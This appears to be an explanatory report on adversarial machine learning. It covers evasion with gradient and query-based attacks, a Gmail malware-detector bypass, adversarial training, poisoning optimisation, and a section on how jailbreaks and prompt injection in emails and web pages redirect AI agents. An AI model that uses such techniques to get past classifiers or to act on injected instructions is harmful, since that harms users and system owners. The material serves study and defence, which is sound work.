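# Adversarial attacks on machine learning compared by timing, frequency and impact

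## The systems, the attackers and the four measures

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of ways to withstand them. These attacks exploit the statistical rule a program has learned from examples, whereas ordinary hacking exploits a stolen password or a bug in a server. The five families of attack are evasion, poisoning, backdoors, privacy attacks and reprogramming. The field is older than the current interest in neural networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates it to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get an email past a spam filter while keeping it readable.

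### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter takes an email and returns a label, spam or legitimate. Nobody writes its rules by hand. The developer collects a training set of emails x₁, x₂, … with their correct labels y₁, y₂, …, and a training algorithm searches a family of candidate functions for the one that fits these examples best. To judge the fit, the algorithm uses a loss function, ℓ(f(x), y), which is zero when the answer f(x) equals the true label y and grows as the answer gets worse. Squared error, (f(x) − y)², is a common choice. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write training as the search for the function with the smallest total loss:

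f* = argmin Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

In a neural network, the candidate functions differ only in their parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the function, and there may be billions of them. The algorithm finds good values by using the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. The gradient points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so the algorithm takes a small step in the opposite direction, computes the gradient again, and repeats.

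An attacker can compute the same kind of derivative with respect to the input. Suppose a filter adds up a weight for each word in a message (+3 for "pills", +1 for "offer", −2 for "meeting") and marks any total above zero as spam. A message with "pills" and "offer" scores 4. The gradient of the score with respect to the word counts is the list of weights, so a spammer who has it can see which changes lower the score most. Misspelling "pills" brings the score down to 1, then adding "meeting" brings it to −1, and the message goes through. Biggio and Roli report that the early attacks on linear filters worked in roughly this way, changing the words with the largest absolute weights first. In a neural network the gradient varies from one input to the next, but software can compute it just as easily.

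During training, the algorithm fits the model's parameters. At inference, or deployment, the finished model answers new inputs and its parameters don't change. In practice the two stages can overlap, because many filters retrain periodically on the mail they receive, so a message the filter classifies today may become a training example next week. Large language models, which produce text rather than labels, go through the same two stages, but their training is split into pre-training on a large amount of internet text and fine-tuning on smaller, more selective datasets. Different organisations often carry out the pre-training and the fine-tuning.

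Learning from past examples makes sense only if future inputs resemble them, an assumption statisticians call stationarity. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, see this assumption as the crux of the problem. An attacker who controls some of the training data or later inputs can deliberately break it.

### Five ways to attack one filter

In evasion, a spammer rewrites a message until the trained filter lets it through, for instance by adding words typical of legitimate mail. In poisoning, the spammer sends messages that the filter will later train on, which changes what it blocks. In an example from Barreno and colleagues, the spammer wants to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends harmless messages that read "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks at single words and ignores their order can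 hardly tell the two apart, so it learns to treat the sales pitch as benign.

An attacker who plants a backdoor makes the filter pass any message that carries a trigger, such as an odd phrase in the signature, while it handles all other mail normally. In a privacy attack, someone queries the filter and uses its answers to work out whether a given private email was in the training set (membership inference), what the training emails contained (training-data extraction), or enough about the filter to build a copy (model extraction). In reprogramming, an attacker finds a fixed way of writing up an unrelated problem as emails, so that "spam" and "legitimate" serve as answers to it. A spam filter would be an odd target for reprogramming. *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes a more natural one, a cat-and-dog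 classifier that an attacker uses to classify digits.

### What an attack can break

Security researchers classify the harm as a loss of integrity, availability or privacy. For a spam filter, the first two correspond to its two kinds of error. Spam that gets through is a false negative, which Barreno and colleagues classify as a loss of integrity. Legitimate mail that the filter blocks is a false positive, and enough false positives destroy availability because the user can no longer rely on receiving mail.

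Definitions that cover other systems have to be wider. The current standard reference is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In this taxonomy, an attack violates integrity if it makes a system work against its intended purpose and produce what the attacker wants. It violates availability if it denies other users timely and reliable access, and privacy if it leaks restricted information about the training data or the model.

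The headings can overlap. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) points out that a spammer may want a filter to block legitimate mail, because a user who loses enough of it is likely to switch the filter off and then see the spam. A merchant could use the same attack to make a competitor's orders go missing.

Reprogramming fits the scheme badly because a reprogrammed filter can still serve its users correctly and leak no secrets. The owner instead loses computing time and control over what the model is used for. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the owner's technical restrictions on a system's use. This goal is a closer fit, but an ordinary classifier seldom has such restrictions.

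### What the attacker knows

Biggio and Roli describe an attacker's knowledge with four components: the training data D, the set of features X (the properties of the input that the model uses, such as word counts), the learning algorithm f, and the trained parameters w. A white-box attacker knows all four. Few real attackers do, but the assumption gives defenders a worst case to test against. A grey-box attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm, but not the training data or the parameters. Such an attacker can collect similar emails, train a surrogate model on them, and craft the attack against the surrogate, hoping it will also work on the target.

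A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Biggio and Roli object that the term wrongly suggests the attacker knows nothing about the system. Anyone who attacks a spam filter knows that it filters spam, and can therefore guess what kind of data it was trained on and what kind of features it uses. Without this knowledge, the attacker would not know what to change. Their example is a malware detector that watches programs as they run. Adding code that never executes does not change the detector's output, so an attacker has to find out at least that it analyses behaviour.

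Black-box attackers also differ in what they get back for each query. Suppose the filter returns a score, and deleting one word lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.91. The spammer now knows how much the deletion helped, and can estimate the gradient by repeating the test on other words, without seeing the model. If the filter returns only the label, and the label is still "spam" after the deletion, the spammer learns nothing from the comparison. The label changes only when an edit moves the message across the boundary between the classes. Vassilev and colleagues therefore separate score-based attacks from decision-based ones, many of which search along that boundary. A spammer who cannot see the recipient's inbox may not even get the label.

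An attacker's knowledge is separate from their power. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can compute its gradients but may still be unable to alter the copy that a company runs.

### The four measures

This report compares the five families of attack by when they act, what access they need, how common they are, and what damage they do.

Timing covers both when the attacker acts and when the harm occurs, because the two may be far apart. For example, a poisoned message has no effect until the filter retrains. Access covers what the attacker must know and what the attacker must be able to change or query.

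Frequency is measured by two counts, research papers and recorded incidents, which are not interchangeable. Researchers choose problems partly because they are tractable or interesting, and many real attacks never become public. Bieringer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which practitioners worried most about model theft and poisoning, while most academic work had focused on evasion.

Damage is the hardest to put on one scale. Experimenters usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that work, and clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Clean accuracy matters because a sharp drop in it tends to reveal an attack. Both figures depend on how strong an attack the experimenter allowed. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend plotting performance against attack strength, and note that the classifier that is more accurate in normal use may perform worse than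 another under attack. Such a curve describes only the model. The harm in deployment depends on what the model's output controls, so a 90 per cent success rate has different consequences for a spam filter than for a car's reading of road signs.

### From three axes to the NIST taxonomy

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues classified attacks on three axes, with two options on each, giving eight classes. The first axis was influence. A causative attack alters training, while an exploratory attack probes or exploits the finished learner without changing its training. The second was specificity, which ranged from attacks on one particular input to attacks meant to cause any error. The third was the security violation, which at that time could only be integrity or availability.

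Their 2010 paper applied the scheme to a spam filter and found that exploratory attacks on the availability of a learning component were uncommon. They suspected this was because an attacker who wants to deny service but cannot influence training can find easier ways to do it. In 2011, Huang and colleagues added privacy as a third kind of violation and acknowledged that the original scheme had not captured it.

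Biggio and Roli reduced all this to a small table, which crosses what the attacker can manipulate with what the attacker wants.

| Attacker can manipulate | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Evasion | (empty) | Model extraction; model inversion |
| Training data | Poisoning that permits later misclassification, including backdoors and trojans | Poisoning that maximises errors | (empty) |

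Model inversion, in the top right cell, means reconstructing sensitive inputs, such as a user's face, from a model's responses. Vassilev and colleagues have since listed attacks that fit both empty cells. They list energy-latency attacks, in which queries drive up a model's computing time and power consumption, as a threat to availability at deployment, and they include backdoor poisoning among the privacy attacks on generative models.

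The NIST taxonomy, published in March 2025, keeps the goals and divides the other dimensions more finely. It sorts attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's objective, capabilities and knowledge, with separate schemes for predictive models, such as classifiers, and generative ones. For predictive models it names six capabilities. Four are control over training data, model parameters, test inputs and source code. The fifth is query access, and the sixth, "label limit", is actually a restriction, under which an attacker can insert training examples but cannot choose their labels. The generative scheme adds control over outside resources, such as web pages and documents that a model reads while it works, which lets an attacker reach a language model without interacting with it directly.

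### Where the names disagree

NIST classifies backdoors under poisoning and model extraction under privacy. It explains that traditional cybersecurity would use the term "confidentiality" for model extraction, but this field has tended to use "privacy" for secrets of the model as well as secrets in the data. Reprogramming does not appear in NIST's diagram of attacks on predictive models, its index or its glossary. Bieringer and colleagues also group poisoning and backdoors together, but they treat membership inference and model stealing as two separate threats and mention reprogramming only in a closing list of additional attacks.

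Lists written for practitioners can use finer categories. Towards Data Science's *How to attack Machine Learning (Evasion, Poisoning, Inference, Trojans, Backdoors)* has six, including reprogramming, and it separates poisoning, trojaning and backdooring. In that article, a poisoner can only add or modify data, whereas a trojaner lacks the original data but has the model and retrains it. A backdoor is hidden behaviour meant to survive later retraining. These differences in access and durability are real, but they make poor boundaries between kinds of attack, because an attacker can plant the same trigger through the data or the weights, and whether it survives retraining is something to measure afterwards.

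"Trojan" is therefore a synonym for "backdoor" below. The NIST glossary also mixes the two terms, though loosely. It defines a trojan as a malicious modification to a model, but then uses the word to mean "backdoor pattern", which it defines as a change to the input. Here "backdoor" means the hidden behaviour, and "trigger" means the pattern that sets it off.

Backdoors are a separate family from poisoning without a trigger because they differ in access and timing. They need access at two stages and stay dormant until the attacker chooses to activate them. Model extraction stays with the privacy attacks, as in the NIST scheme, since it too usually works through queries to a finished model. Its damage needs separate treatment, however, because it harms the model's owner, while membership inference harms the people in the data. Reprogramming resembles evasion in that both alter the input to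 a fixed model, but it is a separate family because the attacker wants useful work from the model rather than a mistake.

Two further words are ambiguous. "Inference" names the stage at which a model answers inputs, but in "membership inference" the attacker does the inferring, and some practitioners call all privacy attacks "inference attacks". "Targeted" can mean that the attacker has chosen which input the model should misjudge or which wrong answer it should give. Biggio and Roli complain about this confusion, and the NIST report uses both senses, applying "targeted" to evasion attacks that aim at a chosen class and to poisoning attacks that aim at a few chosen samples.

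## Evasion of trained models through altered inputs

Spammers carried out evasion attacks by hand for years. In 2005, according to Biggio and Roli, they began putting their text in attached images, where text filters could not read it. Filter makers responded with software that extracts text from images, and the spammers then added random noise to the images. Against a modern image classifier, an attacker can instead calculate which pixels to change and in which direction, and the altered image may look identical to the original.

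### The search for a damaging change

Take a trained model f, an input x with true label y, and the loss ℓ that the developer used in training. The attacker looks for a change d that makes the loss as large as possible while staying within a size limit e:

maximise ℓ(f(x + d), y) subject to ‖d‖ ≤ e

In this form, the attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer t minimises ℓ(f(x + d), t) instead. Some researchers reverse the problem and look for the smallest d that changes the label.

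Suppose a linear classifier multiplies three features by the weights (2, −3, 1), adds the results and answers "yes" if the total is positive. The input (1, 0.5, 0.2) scores 2 − 1.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. An attacker searching for an altered input that gets a "no" can change each feature by up to 0.15. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker reduces the first and third features, which have positive weights, and raises the second, which has a negative weight. The new input (0.85, 0.65, 0.05) scores 1.7 − 1.95 + 0.05 = −0.2, so the answer changes to "no". The score has dropped by 0.15 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.9, the largest drop possible within the limit. Raising all three features by 0.15 would have left the score at 0.7.

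The changes that the limit e allows depend on how we measure ‖d‖. The L∞ limit caps the change to any single feature. In the example, any cap above 0.117 lets the attacker flip the answer. The L2 limit caps the straight-line distance between the old input and the new one. The attacker needs a distance slightly greater than 0.187, mostly from changing the features with the largest weights. The L0 limit caps the number of features that change, but not the size of each change. Changing one feature is enough here, since raising the second feature by slightly more than 0.233 flips the answer. On an image, an L∞ attack typically produces faint noise everywhere, while an L0 attack alters a few pixels strongly.

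In a neural network the gradient takes the place of the weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once and moves every feature by e in the direction that raises the loss:

d = e · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y))

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tests the fast gradient sign method on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The attack changes each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and people can still read the digits easily. A neural network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

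A single step relies on the gradient at x still holding at x + d. In a neural network it changes along the way, so several small steps, each with a fresh gradient, usually do more damage. This method goes by the name of projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

x ← Π(x + a · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y)))

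Here a is the step size, and the projection Π returns any feature that exceeds the limit to that limit. If a pixel starts at 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, with e = 8 and a = 2, four upward steps take it to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient then changes sign, the pixel's value can decrease again.

The loss surface of a network has many peaks, so PGD could easily stop at a low one. To check this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached lay far apart but had very similar loss values. They conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would find much higher peaks, which made PGD a natural test for defences.

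### Why small changes are enough

Changing three features by 0.15 each is easy to notice. Images allow much smaller changes because they have many more features. If a linear classifier has n features whose weights have an average absolute size m, then moving every feature by e in the direction opposite to its weight's sign lowers the score by e·m·n. With three features, m = 2 and e = 0.15, the score falls by 0.9. With 3,000 features and the same m, e = 0.00015 has the same effect. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 features. Random noise is far less effective because it raises the score through some features and lowers it through others, so most of the effect cancels.

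Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to altered inputs because their designers make them behave almost linearly so that they are easy to train. This contradicted the explanations then current, which blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. The team trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and it made errors on 1.6 per cent of ordinary images and 99 per cent of images altered by the sign method.

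*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test of this explanation. Many networks are made of linear pieces joined together, and if the explanation held strictly, an image and its adversarial version would lie on the same piece, but they did not. Moving an image in the direction given by the sign method also crossed more pieces than moving it in a random direction. These results refute the strict version, but a looser one may survive, since a function's slope can stay roughly the same across many pieces. The argument that many small changes add up is proven only for linear models and remains a plausible part of the explanation for deep networks.

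### Attacks without the model's gradients

An attacker who can only query a model can still attack it through a surrogate model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) did this to a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained for them and hosted on its own servers. They could see only the labels it returned.

"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" describes an attack on a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind. The researchers drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, had MetaMind's classifier label them, and trained their own surrogate network on the results. They then altered each image slightly in a direction in which the surrogate's output changed quickly, because those regions reveal most about where the boundaries between classes lie. MetaMind labelled the new images too, and the researchers retrained the surrogate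 on the larger set. Doubling the set six times gave 6,400 labelled images. Finally, they applied the fast gradient sign method to the surrogate and sent the resulting images to MetaMind.

The surrogate recognised only 67 per cent of the test digits, against about 95 per cent for the target, but its adversarial examples still fooled the target 78.72 per cent of the time. Examples from another surrogate, which had started from 150 genuine MNIST images, fooled it 84.24 per cent of the time. Both attacks allowed a large change of 0.3 per pixel. Papernot and colleagues found that the gradients of surrogate and target were correlated, which helps explain why a change that fools one often fools the other.

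If the target returns scores, the attacker can estimate its gradient directly. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, add a faint pattern of random noise to the image and query the model, then subtract the same pattern and query again. If the score of the class they want is higher with the pattern added, the gradient points partly along that pattern. They repeat this with n patterns u₁, u₂, … of strength σ, weight each pattern by the difference it made, and average:

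g ≈ (1 / 2nσ) Σᵢ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

P is the model's score for the target class. The attacker takes a PGD step using g and repeats the process, so each step requires 2n queries.

An attack that uses the model's scores can need fewer queries if it doesn't estimate the gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) covers the image with faint vertical stripes, then repeatedly picks a random square and pushes its colours to the edge of the permitted range. It keeps each change that narrows the true class's lead over the next-highest-scoring class and discards the rest. The squares shrink as the search goes on. On one of the three networks tested, at least half of the successful attacks needed only one query, so the stripes alone were enough.

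*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes an attack that needs only the model's output labels. It starts with an image that the model already classifies as the attacker wants, which can be pure noise or a photograph of the wrong class. The attack repeatedly makes a small random move that keeps the distance to the original image the same, then a small move towards the original, and keeps the result if the label is still the one the attacker wants. The image moves along the boundary between the classes and looks more and more like the original. In one run, a picture that started as a Dalmatian was plainly a cat to human eyes after about 10,000 queries, but the model still labelled it a Dalmatian.

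This procedure makes little use of the moves it rejects, whereas *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses them to estimate the gradient's direction. The attack first finds a point on the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval between the original image and a misclassified one. It then tries many small random changes around that point and records which ones cause misclassification. Adding the directions of those changes and subtracting the directions of the rest gives the estimate. The attack takes a step in the estimated direction, returns to the boundary and repeats the process.

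The original experiments reported these costs:

| Study | Feedback | Goal | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | Labels | Any error, handwritten digits | 6,400 to train the surrogate, then none to craft each example |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | Scores | Any error, photographs | 31 to 197 on average, depending on the network |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Scores | Chosen wrong class, photographs | 11,550 (median) |
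| Brendel and colleagues | Labels | Any error, photographs | About 1.2 million on average, until the change stops shrinking |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Labels | Chosen wrong class, photographs | 2.7 million (median) |

These figures date from 2016 to 2019 and do not measure quite the same thing. Forcing a chosen wrong class is harder than causing any error, and Brendel and colleagues needed far fewer queries when they stopped once the change was barely visible. Still, Ilyas and colleagues needed more than 200 times as many queries when they had only labels instead of scores. They cite an image service that charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, their score-based attack would have cost about $22 per image and the label-only attack about $6,500. Chen and colleagues add that a service can limit the rate of requests or treat many nearly identical images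 as a sign of fraud.

### Road signs and email attachments

In these experiments the attacker controls every pixel that reaches the model. But someone who wants to fool a camera has to alter the object in front of it, and the alteration must keep working as distance, angle and light change. Biggio and Roli trace such physical attacks back to before 2004, when researchers fooled fingerprint readers with fake prints made from plastic-like materials.

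The best-known road-sign study is *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues. They optimised a single pattern of black and white stickers over many images of a stop sign so that it would work under different conditions, then stuck it on a real sign. The target was a research classifier whose parameters they knew. It classified the sign as a speed limit sign in every photograph from stationary tests and in 84.8 per cent of frames in video shot from a moving car. A complete driving system may also compare successive frames or consult a map, so these figures do not measure how often cars would miss stop signs.

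*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a model used by Gmail. Gmail checks attachments in stages. Signature matching catches known malware, a small neural network called Magika helps identify the file type, and a scanner built for that type looks for subtler threats. The researchers targeted Magika so that a malicious PDF would go to a scanner meant for another type of file. They had full white-box access because Google had published Magika with the same parameters that Gmail used.

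Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. The researchers used the gradient to find the most influential bytes, tried replacement values and kept the best. Changing five bytes was enough to fool Magika on 90 per cent of files, but many of those files would no longer have opened. A usable attack can change only bytes that the receiving program ignores, such as comments and metadata. Under that restriction, changing 13 bytes gave a 90 per cent success rate on seven common file formats. Nobody inspects these bytes by eye, so an attacker has no strong reason to change so few, and the count mainly measures how fragile the model is.

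Getting malware through Gmail takes more than fooling Magika. To test the complete attack, the researchers used one malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners had missed. They altered it to fool Magika and the older file-type tools, and removed the ".pdf" extension because Gmail would otherwise have sent the file to the PDF scanner based on its name. Gmail delivered the file to a second account the researchers owned, and it opened normally on Ubuntu Linux. The test shows that the attack was possible, but one file isn't enough to estimate a success rate, and victims on other systems might not open an attachment without an extension.

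Retraining Magika and keeping the new parameters secret reduced the success rate of attacks prepared on one surrogate from 90 to 35 per cent with ten bytes changed, but an attacker who trained more surrogates recovered most of the loss. Google deployed a defence that passes the input through one round of AES, a standard encryption method, with a secret key, and trains the private model on the scrambled bytes. A surrogate trained with a different key learns different patterns, so attacks transfer poorly. Even an attacker with 512 surrogates who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20 per cent of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. The defence depends on secrecy, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who steals the key, or who can query the deployed model many times, can still do better.

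### Training against the attack

Adversarial training is a more general defence. At every step, the training algorithm attacks the current model and then fits the parameters to the altered inputs, with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues express this as a minimum over a maximum, where w stands for the model's parameters and the average runs over the data:

minimise over w: average of [ maximum over ‖d‖ ≤ e of ℓ(f(x + d), y) ]

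The attacker solves the inner maximum, which is the problem from the start of this section, and the developer solves the outer minimum. If the result is close to zero, no permitted change can fool the model on typical data.

How well adversarial training works depends on the attack used to generate the training examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on examples from the sign method and cut the error rate on such examples from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Mądry and colleagues found that, when larger changes were allowed, a network trained this way had no resistance to PGD, because it had learned to handle only the narrow set of examples that the one-step sign method produces. They therefore trained with PGD. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, their network kept 45.8 per cent accuracy under attacks that changed each colour value by up to 8 out of 255.

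Training for robustness lowered accuracy on unaltered inputs to 87.3 per cent, compared with 95.2 per cent for the same architecture with ordinary training. Seven PGD steps before each update also make training take roughly eight times as long, and the network has to be larger, because small ones trained against PGD sometimes learned only to give the same answer every time.

Progress on this benchmark has been slow. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reported reaching 74 per cent under the same limit and estimated that the score would level off near 90 per cent with further scaling. People also scored only about 90 per cent on the attacked images, because some of the changes had altered what the picture showed. The size limit is only a proxy for whether an image still means the same to a person, and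 it starts to fail at this level.

A model's measured robustness depends on the attack used to test it. Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network, trained against L∞ changes, also resisted L2 changes well. When Andriushchenko and colleagues retested it at an L2 limit of 2.5, its accuracy was 69.2 per cent under PGD from a single starting point, 36 per cent under PGD with a hundred restarts, and 2.4 per cent under their own attack, which changes random squares of the image. Researchers call this gradient masking, in which the network still makes errors but its gradients are no longer a useful guide to them. An earlier defence, defensive distillation, had failed in the same way. Brendel and colleagues report that it seemed to cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100 per cent to 0.5 per cent, until attackers recovered almost all of it by taking the gradient at an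 earlier point in the network. Evaluators now often use AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, including the one based on random squares.

Adversarial training also protects only against the changes the developer anticipated. In Nasr and colleagues' experiments with Magika, attacks succeeded almost every time once they changed more bytes than the training had covered. Training against ten-byte changes lowered accuracy on unaltered files from 99 to 97 per cent, and training against 15-byte changes lowered it to below 90. They considered this loss too great for a system that sorts files for millions of people.

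### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A language model takes in text, and words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. The limit on the size of the change also matters much less, because the attacker's text rarely has to resemble a harmless original. As in other evasion attacks, the model's parameters stay fixed, and the attacker searches for an input that makes the trained behaviour fail.

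In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants output that the developer has trained the model to refuse. In prompt injection, the attacker supplies instructions that override the ones the model should follow. The attacker often puts these in a web page or an email that the model reads for someone else, who becomes the victim. The terms overlap, and some security bodies treat jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

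Jailbreaks are possible because refusal is a learned behaviour. The developer trains the model on examples of requests to refuse and requests to answer, and no set of examples covers every way of asking. The model may answer a request it should refuse if the request looks unlike anything in training, for much the same reason that a spam filter misses unusual spam.

Prompt injection also works because the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents reach the model as one sequence of text. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, explains that current models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data, and only predict what text comes next. Early writers compared the problem to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for ordinary data. Programmers can prevent that by sending commands and data to the database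 separately. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers the comparison dangerous because it leads defenders to expect a similar fix for language models, and there may never be one. Developers can train a model to give less weight to text from outside sources, but an attacker can try to overcome this tendency because the software does not enforce it as a rule.

Filters that look for known phrases help little, because countless wordings can have the same effect. McHugh also points out that an injection need not make the model do anything it would normally refuse. For example, an agent that manages someone's mail has permission to send messages. Sending one is harmful only because a stranger asked for it. The message itself may look ordinary, in which case a filter trained to spot dangerous content would miss it. If the agent keeps a memory, the planted instruction can also remain after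 the conversation ends.

Gradient methods also work on text, with some adaptation. Nasr and colleagues adapted their byte-changing attack from a method Zou and colleagues designed for language models. That method uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for a piece of text, tests them and keeps the best. Simpler attacks from the early literature, such as adding spaces or an irrelevant sentence, no longer have much effect on recent models.

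Success rates depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports results on a set of strong prompt injections assembled by the security company Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded about 5 per cent of the time, at least one of ten succeeded about a third of the time, and at least one of a hundred succeeded 63 per cent of the time. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of a hundred would almost always have succeeded, so some test scenarios must have been much harder to break than others. The single-attempt rate therefore understates the risk from an attacker who can easily retry. Detection is also imperfect. McHugh cites work by Giarrusso and colleagues in which adding a taxonomy of jailbreak techniques to the prompt raised GPT-5's detection rate from 65.9 to 78 per cent.

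### Inputs that consume computing time

In the energy-latency attacks that NIST lists, the attacker tries to increase the time or energy a model needs to produce an answer, rather than change the answer. The formula for evasion still applies, with computing time or energy in place of the loss. These attacks work best on models whose workload varies with the input. A language model generates its output piece by piece, so an input that provokes a very long answer occupies the hardware for longer. Unusual strings of characters can also add work, because they can break up into many more pieces than ordinary words of the same length. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, used such inputs to increase the energy consumption of vision and language models by a factor of 10 to 200. Other users wait longer, and the operator pays for the extra computation. Capping the time or output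 length per query limits the damage, but also cuts off some legitimate requests that need a lot of work.

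## Poisoning of training data and model updates

Unlike evasion, poisoning can make a model err on unaltered inputs, which suits an attacker who can't control the input at inference. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer that wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer can't rewrite those emails, but it can email people whose mail the filter learns from.

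NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers used fake network traffic to mislead a program that generated signatures for computer worms.

### How ten examples move a boundary

Suppose a classifier takes a single number and assigns it to the class with the nearer mean. Its training set has 100 examples of class A, with a mean of 0, and 100 of class B, with a mean of 10. The boundary lies halfway between the means, at 5.

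An attacker adds ten examples at 50 and labels them A. These make up 4.8 per cent of the 210 examples now in the training set. The mean of class A rises to 500/110 = 4.55, and the boundary moves to (4.55 + 10)/2 = 7.27. The classifier now assigns inputs between 5 and 7.27 to class A instead of class B, and classifies all other inputs as before.

The position of the poisoned examples matters as much as their number. Ten typical class B examples, located at 10 but labeled A, would have moved the boundary only to 5.45. Ten located at 50 move it five times as far, because each example shifts the mean in proportion to its distance from it.

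### Choosing the poison by optimisation

For most models the attacker can't find the best poison by hand. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, write the task as two nested problems. In slightly simplified notation:

maximise over P: L(V, w\*)

where w\* = argmin over w of L(T ∪ P, w)

T is the clean training data, P is the poison, and L(S, w) is the loss on a dataset S of a model with parameters w. The inner problem is ordinary training on a dataset that includes the poison. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the poison so that the trained model does as badly as possible on V, a set of clean examples. An attacker who wants particular wrong answers labels the examples in V with those answers and minimises the loss instead. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes the usual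 procedure, in which the attacker alternates between training the model and using the result to improve the poison.

To improve a poison example x, the attacker needs to know how the trained parameters would change if x moved slightly. At the exact minimum of the training loss, the gradient with respect to w is zero. It must still be zero after x moves and the model retrains, which determines how w\* has to change:

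dw\*/dx = −H⁻¹ · ∂(∇w L)/∂x

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one row and one column for each parameter. It has a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters, and the time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. The formula also assumes that training has reached an exact minimum, which is rarely practical for a deep network. According to Muñoz-González and colleagues, earlier attacks of this kind therefore worked only on simpler models.

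Back-gradient optimisation runs training for a fixed number of steps, then works backwards through them, adding up the poison's effect on each. Storing the parameters from every step would take too much memory, so the method recomputes them by reversing the training updates. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of steps.

Cruder approximations are faster but can fail on large networks. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) compared two on a face classifier. Influence functions approximate the Hessian, while the team's own method leaves it out and treats retraining as a single gradient step. When only the last layer was trainable, influence functions took 5.4 hours per attack. The team's method took 40 seconds but did less than half the damage. When all 134 million parameters were trainable, influence functions would have needed more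 than a day per attack. The team's method took 55 seconds but did less damage than mislabeling examples.

Most of these methods also produce poison one example at a time. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) instead generate tens of thousands of poison examples together. They treat poisoning as a game in which the attacker moves first and the training algorithm responds.

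### Wrong labels and lower overall accuracy

In label flipping, the simplest form of poisoning, the attacker gives ordinary examples wrong labels, which requires no knowledge of the model. Some services make this easy. PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files, let users confirm or correct its verdicts, and Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that a malicious user could submit false corrections.

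An attacker may need to flip a large share of the labels to lower a model's overall accuracy, but optimised poison is more efficient. Muñoz-González and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 1,000 handwritten digits and almost doubled its error rate with less than 6 per cent poison. Random label flips did far less damage. In another test, which aimed to make the classifier mistake 8s for 3s, less than 4 per cent poison raised the error rate on 8s from about 20 to 50 per cent and had little effect on most other digits.

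They also poisoned spam filters trained on only 100 emails. When poison made up 15 per cent of the data, the error rate reached 30 per cent for two linear classifiers and 25 per cent for a small neural network. Poison made for one linear classifier worked almost as well on the other, but poison made for the neural network did much less harm to the linear ones.

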